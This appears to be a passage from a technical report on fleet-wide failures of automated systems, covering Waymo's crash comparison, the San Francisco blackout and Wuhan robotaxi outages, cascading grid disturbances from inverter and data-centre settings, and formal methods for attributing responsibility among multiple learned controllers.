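- It concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, since minor scrapes rarely appear in police records.
- It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them never reach the police.
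- It uses human crashes from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.
- It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both of their cars count, just as a Waymo car counts whenever it is in a crash. US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo with the lower number would make its cars look worse than they are.

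These choices affect the size of the reduction but not its direction. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers, and leaving it out gives a reduction of 73%. With both changes, the reduction is still about 60%.

### What the comparison leaves out

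Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, when the fleet had driven fewer miles, that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo also acknowledges several gaps. The figures for human drivers don't account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and they cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo's cars might have a smaller advantage over sober, attentive drivers, but nobody has reliable figures for how many miles they drive.

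The record is also still too short to judge the rarest outcomes, such as deaths. Waymo has driven only about the death-free distance that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, and its software changed over the years it took to drive it.

Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, where the reduction is 48%. These make up almost half of its injury crashes. The 48% figure covers both crashes in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead and those in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, so it doesn't show whether the cars brake in ways that surprise people.

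Waymo's method counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police records leave out vehicles that weren't hit. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes some harm that robotaxis can cause, especially in fleet failures. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. An ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi doesn't count either, since nobody has crashed.

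Baidu has made a similar claim with less detail. In November 2026 its chief, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). To check this ratio, outsiders would need the crash counts and a description of the human drivers used for comparison.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

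On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Three days later, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

A Waymo car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross a junction. The assistant answers the request but doesn't steer the car, which waits for the reply. Waymo introduced this check when its fleet was small, and it worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, so many cars sent requests at once that the assistants fell behind, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies.

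The most detailed accounts come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) submitted one in January, and the city answered in February with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| from 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals; its cars cope without notable problems |
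| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| about 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is keeping a fire crew from a burning building; one of them is still on hold ten minutes later |
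| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports of robotaxi problems to the city reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help, as the regulator defines such events. Many cars stopped more than once. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistake the number of stops for the number of cars and describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, so someone had to collect a car at most about 64 times.

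The city identified 42 incidents involving automated cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car, and one public transport vehicle was stuck behind a stalled robotaxi for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

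Waymo and the city disagree about some details. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city found at least four such incidents. The city warns that its figures are probably too low, because its staff were dealing with the emergency and had little time to record robotaxi problems. It also can't always separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut, which would have jammed the streets anyway.

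The backlog did not cause every blockage of an emergency vehicle. A robotaxi blocked the fire crew at the substation more than two hours before the surge in requests. The city's first complaint about a stalled Waymo car also came early, at about 2:30 pm, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. But the ambulance and the second fire crew got stuck when the assistants were already overloaded.

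### How the queue grew

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent per minute, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the fleet sends 20 requests a minute and the remote assistants can answer 15. The queue grows by five cars a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point will wait 20 minutes. If requests then fall to 10 a minute, the assistants need another hour to clear the backlog.

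The real queue would have grown more slowly as it lengthened, since a waiting car doesn't reach the next dark signal. But waiting cars hold up traffic, which can leave other cars needing help too.

Capacity that is ample on a normal day can fail in this way because, in a blackout, every car meets dark signals at the same time and the requests rise together. Suppose the same cars normally send an average of 10 requests a minute, or 600 an hour, at unrelated times. Random variation would rarely move the hourly total by more than about 50, so assistants who can answer 900 an hour would almost never fall far behind.

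At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives said the company had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's product director argued that their location made no difference in the blackout and that the company can add staff when demand rises. However, the capacity available on the evening of the blackout was too low.

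Suspending the service could not clear the streets immediately. Waymo's policy was to let passengers finish their trips, and empty cars still had to drive through the same dark junctions to park or return to a depot. This may explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

### Cars that blocked each other

Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. He argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this kind of gridlock is hard to resolve if the company manages each car independently instead of as part of a larger system.

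Suppose three robotaxis are stopped in a line and each has asked for help. If the assistants answer the last car first, it still can't move because the other two are in the way. By the time the road clears, the situation may have changed and the car may have to ask again. Answering the first car would let all three move up. A better queue would rank requests by how much traffic each car is holding up, and put any car blocking an ambulance first.

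Smith suspects that companies across the industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning such requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He was writing before Waymo explained the backlog, and also considered whether the power cut had disrupted wireless communication or the cars had rejected the assistants' suggestions. Waymo's account supports overload as the cause. But a larger disaster could also disable the mobile network, and extra assistants would then be of no use.

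Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure" by the company. Each car drove cautiously, as its designers intended, and the harm came from hundreds of cars doing so at once with too few people to respond to them. The event therefore fits the definition of a coordination failure, although the cars were not trained to work together.

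### What Waymo changed

One of Waymo's two main technical changes was an internal alert that warns managers when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. In the invented example, managers who reacted after ten minutes would find 50 cars waiting and a delay of just over three minutes. In San Francisco, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service.

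The company can also mark an area as blacked out and tell the whole fleet. The cars then don't need to ask for help at dark signals, as the product director explained in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This addresses the cause more directly because it reduces the number of requests. If the message halved the 20 requests a minute in the example, there would be no queue.

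But this change removes a human check when junctions are most chaotic, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle a dark signal on their own. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, although assistants had confirmed some of them. The message is another shared service, so if it arrives late or marks the wrong area, it affects every car that relies on it.

Waymo told the city that it had also improved staffing for emergencies and introduced a way to rank urgent problems. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had also refused in January to give the number of stops. The company released that number three weeks later.

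During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting effective help. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, a larger share of a fleet stopped at the same time in Wuhan, then Apollo Go's most important city. From about 9 pm on 31 March, police received calls about robotaxis stuck in the road. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped (Li and Woo, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Some were in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides.

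Passengers could open the doors, but many felt safer inside. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes one passenger's account of that evening. His car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and customer service didn't answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. His trip took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency system responded, so at least this car could move once it had help.

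Wuhan's police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause. More specific explanations point to the connection between the cars and Baidu's computers:

- A police officer at the scene described signals to around 100 cars being cut off at the same time, as Financial News (2026) reported.
- Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered a communication breakdown more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once.
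- A column published in July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with the cloud and that this triggered a rule to stop where they were. It doesn't name a source for this.

These explanations are compatible, but none comes from a published investigation. City officials promised on 2 April to release their findings. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a cloud service, a mobile network or a software update failed first, or whether the same failure could happen in another city.

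Accounts of collisions also differ, and the number of crashes remains unclear. Police reported that nobody was hurt. Videos showed other drivers rear-ending stopped robotaxis, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes one clip that appeared to show a collision on a highway. The July column mentions several rear-end crashes. These accounts may be consistent, since the crashes could have caused no injuries.

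Baidu's Apollo Go stopped taking passengers throughout Wuhan on 1 April. China also suspended new licences for driverless cars, which affected Baidu's competitors too (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026). The authorities had lifted the suspension by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

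In early August, passengers could again order cars in the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang, three districts outside the busy centre (凤凰网科技, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). Users in the development zone completed trips, but people in Caidian who placed orders waited a long time without getting a car. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that in November local officials were still describing road tests in preparation for a phased return to commercial service.

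### Two later events in California

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic jam that followed San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks. Several ran out of battery and crews towed them away, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Human drivers were stuck in the same jam, so the robotaxis were not its only cause. But a car with a flat battery can't move even when the road clears. A company can reduce this risk by fully charging its cars before a large event or keeping them away from it. These decisions concern the whole fleet and have little to do with how each car drives.

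At least two Waymo cars also drove over lit fireworks that weekend, and one caught fire. This looks more like an ordinary driving error, in which a car fails to recognise a hazard. But if the software treats fireworks as harmless, every car running it may make the same mistake on the same night.

Driving decisions were also the problem in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, and reported no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Because several cars made the same error at one closure, the fault may lie in their shared software or road information. The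 human figures in Waymo's crash comparison exclude freeways, so the 82% reduction is not evidence that its cars are safer there.

### When stopping is the hazard

An automated car that can't continue is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, a stopped or otherwise stable state. For a single car, stopping is usually reasonable because other drivers can go around it and a crew can collect it.

When many cars stop together, they can block several routes at once, including the ones that recovery crews and ambulances need. Stopping in lane may still be the best option for a car whose sensors or brakes have failed, but a car that has only lost its connection can still detect the road and steer, so it could pull over or drive to a safer place. Zhu thought the cars in Wuhan should ideally have moved to the roadside. China has since drafted a standard that would require cars to manage such situations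 without remote help.

Smith has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that a car doesn't meet it just by stopping. Under the industry's levels of automation, a level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. If a car waits in a busy lane for a remote assistant to reply, when a human driver would not wait there, Smith considers level 3 the better description.

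The cars in San Francisco and Wuhan appear to have stopped under different fallback rules. Waymo's cars were still connected and waiting for an answer from remote assistants, while Apollo Go's cars reportedly stopped because they had lost their connection. An engineer could test the first rule in simulation by overloading the remote assistants, and the second by disconnecting the whole fleet. Disconnecting only one car would miss the main danger in both cases, which is that many cars stop at once.

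The reported causes of both events were mostly outside the learned controller, in fallback rules, communication links and staffing. A proof that the network never chooses an unsafe steering command would have prevented neither event. Neither provides evidence about jointly trained teams. Jointly trained cars could have the same problem if they depended on similar services, and might have others if each car also relied on its neighbours to keep moving.

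### Why crash rates miss fleet failures

The San Francisco blackout hardly affects Waymo's safety figures. They count crashes, so they would not include a delayed ambulance, even if the patient's condition got worse. Ten additional injury crashes during the blackout would also have changed the figures only slightly. Waymo's rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

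A rate per mile also does not show the effect of fleet size. If a company doubles its fleet and each car drives as before, the number of crashes doubles but the rate stays the same. In the invented queue, doubling the cars without adding assistants would raise requests to 40 a minute. After an hour, 1,500 cars would be waiting, and a new request would wait 100 minutes, five times as long as before. If the company also doubled the number of assistants, the delay would stay at 20 minutes, but 600 cars would be standing in the road instead of 300. This calculation ignores that waiting cars stop sending requests, but it shows why the risk can grow faster than the fleet.

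Waymo's 271 million miles provide strong evidence about how often its cars hit things on ordinary streets, but very little about how often a shared failure will stop many of them. Those miles include very few events as large as the blackout, and cars that go through the same blackout are not independent trials.

Measuring that second risk requires different data, such as how many cars stop at once, for how long, where they stand and how quickly the company responds. San Francisco has asked the regulator to make these data public and to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. It also wants companies to rehearse the plans with the city. Waymo maintains that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the regulator needs to address in its current rulemaking. The city is concerned about a larger emergency, such as an earthquake that cuts power and communications while fires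 are burning, at a time when several companies have many more cars on the streets.

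## What automatic grid controls have shown in large disturbances

The automatic controls in the following disturbances were inverter settings, protective switches and backup-power systems that followed fixed rules, not learned ones. But they provide the closest observed record of many devices reacting locally to one shared signal, such as the grid's voltage or frequency. In each case, most of the devices worked as configured, and their combined response caused a new disturbance.

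### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Shortly after 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. A 49-member expert panel found that the blackout had many interacting causes. Its final report was published in March 2026 by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators (ENTSO-E, 2026). The blackout was the first in Europe in which excessive voltage drove the collapse.

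*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains why voltage can rise when lines carry little power. A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which hardly changes, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. When the current falls, the line absorbs less reactive power, so the voltage rises.

In the half hour before the collapse, power on the Iberian grid oscillated twice. Investigators traced the first oscillation to inverter controls in southern Spain. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting ten lines and reducing exports to France, among other measures. These steps reduced the current in each line, so the voltage rose, although it stayed within its limits.

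ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describe what happened next:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| from 12:32:00 | Voltages rise; large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| by 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units lose 208 MW; net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems disconnect |
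| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
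| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected raised the voltage, because it stopped absorbing reactive power and because the lines that had carried its output now carried less current. The higher voltage then caused more plants to disconnect.

Spain's rules made the problem worse even before plants tripped. Renewable plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that generates 100 units of active power and absorbs 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 if it halved its output, so the voltage would rise. An inverter with droop control would instead absorb more as the voltage rose. In Portugal, renewable plants larger than 1 MW help control the voltage, and no generators there disconnected until 12:33:18.

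Spain's renewable plants did not react to the voltage until they disconnected, which pushed it even higher. The stability condition that Feng and colleagues built into their learned voltage controllers would have ruled out this behaviour, because it makes every controller push a high voltage back down.

Other sources of voltage control also fell short. Only ten conventional power stations were controlling voltage, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant. The rules required generators to match their reactive power targets at least 75% of the time, but several large ones did not and faced no financial penalty. Spain also had reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time.

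The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

### Settings that nobody had checked

Until 12:33:18, the voltage on Spain's main transmission network was below 435 kV, a level at which plants should have stayed connected. Some tripped anyway, either because their protection was set below the required limit or because it acted instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The panel also found that some plants' own voltage control was poorly designed, so the voltage inside their local networks may have been higher than on the transmission network.

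Even correct settings left little room for error, because Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The upper limit used elsewhere in Europe is 420 kV.

The operators could barely monitor rooftop solar systems. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that these systems disconnected as the transmission voltage rose. Each system was tiny, but together they contributed meaningfully to the imbalance.

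The emergency system then made the voltage problem worse. As plants disconnected, the frequency fell, and automatic equipment cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but it also raised the voltage further by removing loads that absorbed reactive power and by reducing the current in the lines. Bialek notes that blocking this response would not have prevented the blackout. The panel confirmed that the equipment worked as designed, but its designers had prepared mainly for falling frequency, not for a cascade caused by high voltage.

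### Virginia, 10 July 2024

Loads can also leave the grid simultaneously. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected together after a fault on a single line, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. The review omits the location, but PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, places the event in the zone of Dominion, a Virginia utility.

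At about 7 pm, a device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The line's protection disconnected the line, then automatically tried to reconnect it several times in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage to 25% to 40% of its normal level.

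Data centres have batteries or flywheels that supply power during a voltage dip. Many systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers, but some count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them manually. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours.

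The problem came from the combined timing of the reconnection attempts and the counters, neither of which had malfunctioned. Trying again often restores a line quickly, and repeated dips are a good reason to expect more. The dips came in three pairs, at about 0, 16 and 76 seconds. If more than a minute had separated each pair from the next, a counter with the typical setting would never have reached three. A test with a single dip would have missed the problem. NERC advises grid companies to consider such loads when they configure reconnection attempts, although longer waits between attempts would also delay the line's return when a fault is only temporary.

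With less load on the grid, the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and the local voltage to 1.07 times nominal. Operators had to lower the voltage but considered neither value dangerous. A much larger event of the same kind followed two years later, on 22 July 2026, when another line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centres drawing 2,970 MW to switch to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to leave the grid. In total, PJM's load fell by about 3,800 MW. PJM considers the data centres' settings too sensitive and has since proposed connection rules (PJM, 2026) to keep them on the grid during routine faults.

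### Solar inverters in California, 16 August 2016

In 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. After one of them, the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation, even though the lines' protection had cleared the short circuit correctly. A 2017 joint report by NERC and the western reliability organisation WECC attributed about 700 MW of the loss to a measurement error. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage wave. The inverters estimated the frequency from this distorted wave almost instantly, got a value below 57 Hz and tripped, although the grid's true frequency had barely moved from 60 Hz.

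Most of the other lost generation came from inverters that stopped supplying current because the voltage was too low, a response called momentary cessation. Many of the computer models that plant owners had filed for grid studies did not represent this response accurately, and in 2018 NERC asked the owners for corrected models. Standard simulations also could not reproduce the measurement error, because they track voltage and frequency as smooth quantities and leave out the distorted wave.

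This problem is more basic than an inaccurate number in a model. The simulated inverters never received the input that triggered the error, so operators could have run thousands of simulated faults without finding it. A learned controller trained in the same kind of simulator would not encounter that input either.

Grid operators often have no suitable models of data centres. After the 2024 event, NERC advised grid companies to start requiring models of how large loads respond to disturbances.

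### One signal and a simultaneous response

Germany found a similar problem before it caused a blackout. Rules from 2005 and 2006 required small generators to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. A high frequency indicates surplus power, so switching off a few generators helps. Solar power was negligible at the time, as Döring of the consultancy Ecofys points out. By 2011, solar systems totalling about 9 gigawatts could have shut down together, according to the German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*. Europe's reserves could replace up to 3 gigawatts.

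If a surplus of 2 gigawatts pushes the frequency to 50.2 Hz and 9 gigawatts of solar power then switch off, the grid is suddenly 7 gigawatts short, more than twice what the reserves can cover. Each solar installation is right to reduce its output, but together they cut too much, much like the two inverters that were stable only when operated separately.

Among other corrections, FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) considered assigning different switch-off frequencies to different types of inverter, so that they would not all disconnect at once, and making inverters reduce their output gradually along a curve. The study identified about 315,000 systems for retrofitting and excluded small rooftop systems on family homes. A law of July 2012 gave owners and grid companies three years to complete the work. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement*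 (2014) reports that the work was delayed because it involved grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers. Gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to stabilise the frequency, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*.

In Germany, generators with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would also have switched off if the frequency had fallen to 49.5 Hz. Low frequency indicates a shortage of power, so even a single shutdown would have made the shortage worse. The Iberian plants had the same fault with voltage, because their shutdowns worsened the voltage problem that triggered them.

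Varying the plants' trip settings can stop such a cascade, but only if the settings are further apart than the voltage increase from each trip. Suppose ten plants are all set to trip at 430 kV and each trip raises the voltage by 1 kV. When the voltage reaches 430 kV, all ten disconnect and it rises to 440 kV. If their settings instead start at 430 kV and are 2 kV apart, the first trip raises the voltage only to 431 kV and the cascade stops. If the settings are 0.5 kV apart, the first trip raises the voltage enough to trip two more plants, and the cascade continues until all ten have disconnected. Spain had almost no room to spread settings between its operating limit and the voltage at which plants could disconnect, so active voltage control would have been a better remedy there.

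### What carries over to learned controllers

Identical training could have the same effect as identical settings. If thousands of inverters run copies of the same neural network, one unusual voltage can make them all reduce their output at once. Controllers from different makers could also respond alike if developers trained them on the same test grids or rewarded them for following the same electricity price. In Spain, some of the rapid changes in output came from ordinary generators following schedules and market signals.

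A neural network's response is also harder to read from a data sheet. A data sheet can state the rule "three dips in one minute" in one line, and an engineer who reads it can predict what a data centre will do. A network with memory could learn a similar response without anyone intending it, and an engineer would have to search through sequences of dips to find it. The methods of Hosseini and colleagues can analyse such sequences, but their tests with teams covered only short ones. However, a readable setting is useful only if someone checks it. In Spain the settings were ordinary numbers, but many diverged from the requirements and nobody corrected them in time.

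Learned controllers may have advantages. Developers can replay the Iberian cascade or the six Virginian dips during training and reward the controllers for keeping the grid stable. They can also train them to respond at different levels, or build in a stability condition such as Feng and colleagues'. But developers can train only on events that their simulator reproduces. Before April 2025, few would have thought to include a blackout caused by high voltage. And if the simulator models neighbouring equipment inaccurately, the controllers would learn to rely on behaviour that the real equipment doesn't have.

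A learned controller might absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises, but the protective equipment would remain in place and would still disconnect the inverter if set too low. The gap between understanding one device and understanding many also exists without learning. Bialek writes that engineers understand individual inverters well, but not the effects of connecting thousands of them to one grid.

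There is no known public record of a learned controller causing a grid disturbance. This is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because hardly any of them control grid equipment. Investigators might also struggle to identify one as the cause. In the Iberian case, the panel could not explain some of the disconnections because of gaps in the data, and the two inverter manufacturers supplied their data voluntarily, as pv magazine reported. If those inverters had run learned controllers, the panel would also have needed the exact version of each neural network and a record of its inputs in the seconds before it acted.

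## Who answers for a failure that no single controller caused

Three car chargers share a power line that trips if two or more of them run at once. One evening all three run, and the line trips. Finding a cause usually starts with the "but for" test, under which an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Without charger 1, chargers 2 and 3 would still have tripped the line, and the same reasoning applies to each of the others. No charger therefore counts as a cause under this test, even though their combined load is the only thing that went wrong.

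### Degrees of responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl extended the test to count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some change to the other acts. If charger 2 had been off, the line would have tripped with charger 1 running but not with charger 1 off too, so charger 1 is a cause. The other two chargers are causes by the same reasoning.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each act came to being decisive. If k is the smallest number of changes after which the outcome depends on the act, then

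degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

One change is enough to make each charger decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any single vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this approach with legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. Under that test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough for the harm. Chargers 1 and 2 together were enough to trip the line, but charger 2 alone was not, so charger 1 is a cause under this test too.

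Which chargers count as causes can depend on how much detail the causal model includes. Suppose the three chargers started one second apart and the line tripped when the second one started, so the third connected to a dead line. Under a model that records only which chargers were on, all three are causes. If the model also records when the line tripped, the third is not a cause, because its start had no effect. An investigator would need accurate timestamps to choose between the two models.

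These degrees of responsibility do not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew before acting. Suppose only two chargers run, and they belong to different firms. If firm 1 had good reason to put the chance of another charger running at only 10%, its responsibility is 1 but its blame is 0.1. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may depend on what someone should have known. If the grid company's records showed that the other charger ran every evening, firm 1's blame would be close to 1.

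### Replaying a team's decisions

In a learned team, changing one agent's action also changes what the others observe and do next. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adapt the definitions to the standard model of such teams. That model gives only the probability of each next state, which can't settle what would have happened on one particular evening. The researchers therefore write every state, observation, memory and action as a fixed function of what came before it and a noise term. For the state, this is

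Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

where A is the joint action and U represents chance, such as a gust of wind. An investigator who knows the noise terms can replay the event:

1. Keep every noise term as it was.
2. Replace one action, or a small set of actions.
3. Run the model again and let all the controllers respond to the new situation.
4. If the failure disappears, and no smaller part of the change would have prevented it, the replaced actions are a but-for cause.

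A replay can include decisions that no controller actually made. Suppose a line can't carry one more charger. A controller starts its charger at 6 pm and trips the line, but if it had not started then, it would have tried at 7 pm. Preventing the trip means changing both decisions, so Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the controller a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A controller that would have tried only once gets 1. The controller that would have tried again therefore gets less responsibility for the same failure. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving a controller's own hypothetical decisions out of the count, which gives 1 in both cases.

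The formula can also average over all the causes of a failure. The three-charger failure has three causes, one for each pair of chargers. Each charger is half of two pairs and no part of the third, so a plain average gives it (1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

The framework can handle learned policies, but the researchers tested it on hand-written ones. The test used 250 card games in which a team of two agents failed to beat another pair. For one five-round draw, a program found 19 minimal sets of changes that would have won the team the game. As the formula took more details of these changes into account, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other. So even with complete information and simple rules, the choice of formula can change which agent appears more responsible.

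The program tried every alternative, which would take too long for most real systems. Three cars that each make ten decisions a second produce 1,800 decisions in a minute. These form 1.6 million pairs and 970 million groups of three, before counting the different actions each car could have taken. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) instead uses a tree search that concentrates on promising combinations.

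### What the logs must contain

Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the investigator knows every policy and every noise term. A real investigator would have to recover them from records, including:

- the exact version of each controller and its memory at the start of the event;
- every observation and message, with its time of arrival;
- the action each controller proposed and the action the device took, which differ if a shield intervened;
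- any random choices the software made, and measurements of outside events.

Even perfect records don't always determine what would have happened if a controller had acted differently. Suppose a warehouse robot's wheels slip in half of all trials, whether it drives fast or slowly. In one trial it drives fast, slips and hits another robot. In one possible model, half the trials have an oily patch that makes the robot slip at either speed. In another, every trial has a patch, but half the patches cause a slip only at high speed and the other half only at low speed. Both models predict a 50% chance of slipping at each speed, so these trials can't distinguish them. But the robot would still have slipped at low speed in the first model, so its speed is a cause of the collision only in the second.

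Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a type of model that rules out some counter-intuitive answers. Under that type of model, the robot would have slipped anyway. This is an assumption about the world, and two firms in a dispute would have reason to prefer different assumptions.

The result also depends on which alternatives count as available. If charger 3 supplies an ambulance and must stay on, an investigator may decide that switching it off was never an option. Its responsibility then falls from 1/2 to 0, while the other two keep 1/2. Similarly, a robotaxi that stops in its lane after losing its connection had no better action if its software gave it no way to pull over, but its designers chose which actions it could take.

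The failure has no single cause in a model that includes only the chargers, but an investigator can add such design decisions to the model. Suppose the grid company could have installed a limiter that allows only one charger to run. The line would not have tripped with the limiter, so the limiter's absence passes the ordinary but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1.

### Dividing the whole failure

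Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they can't be used directly to divide a bill. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, always divides the full amount. It gives each agent the average change it causes when the agents join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Any two of the three chargers are enough to trip the line, so the second to join always trips it. Each charger is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

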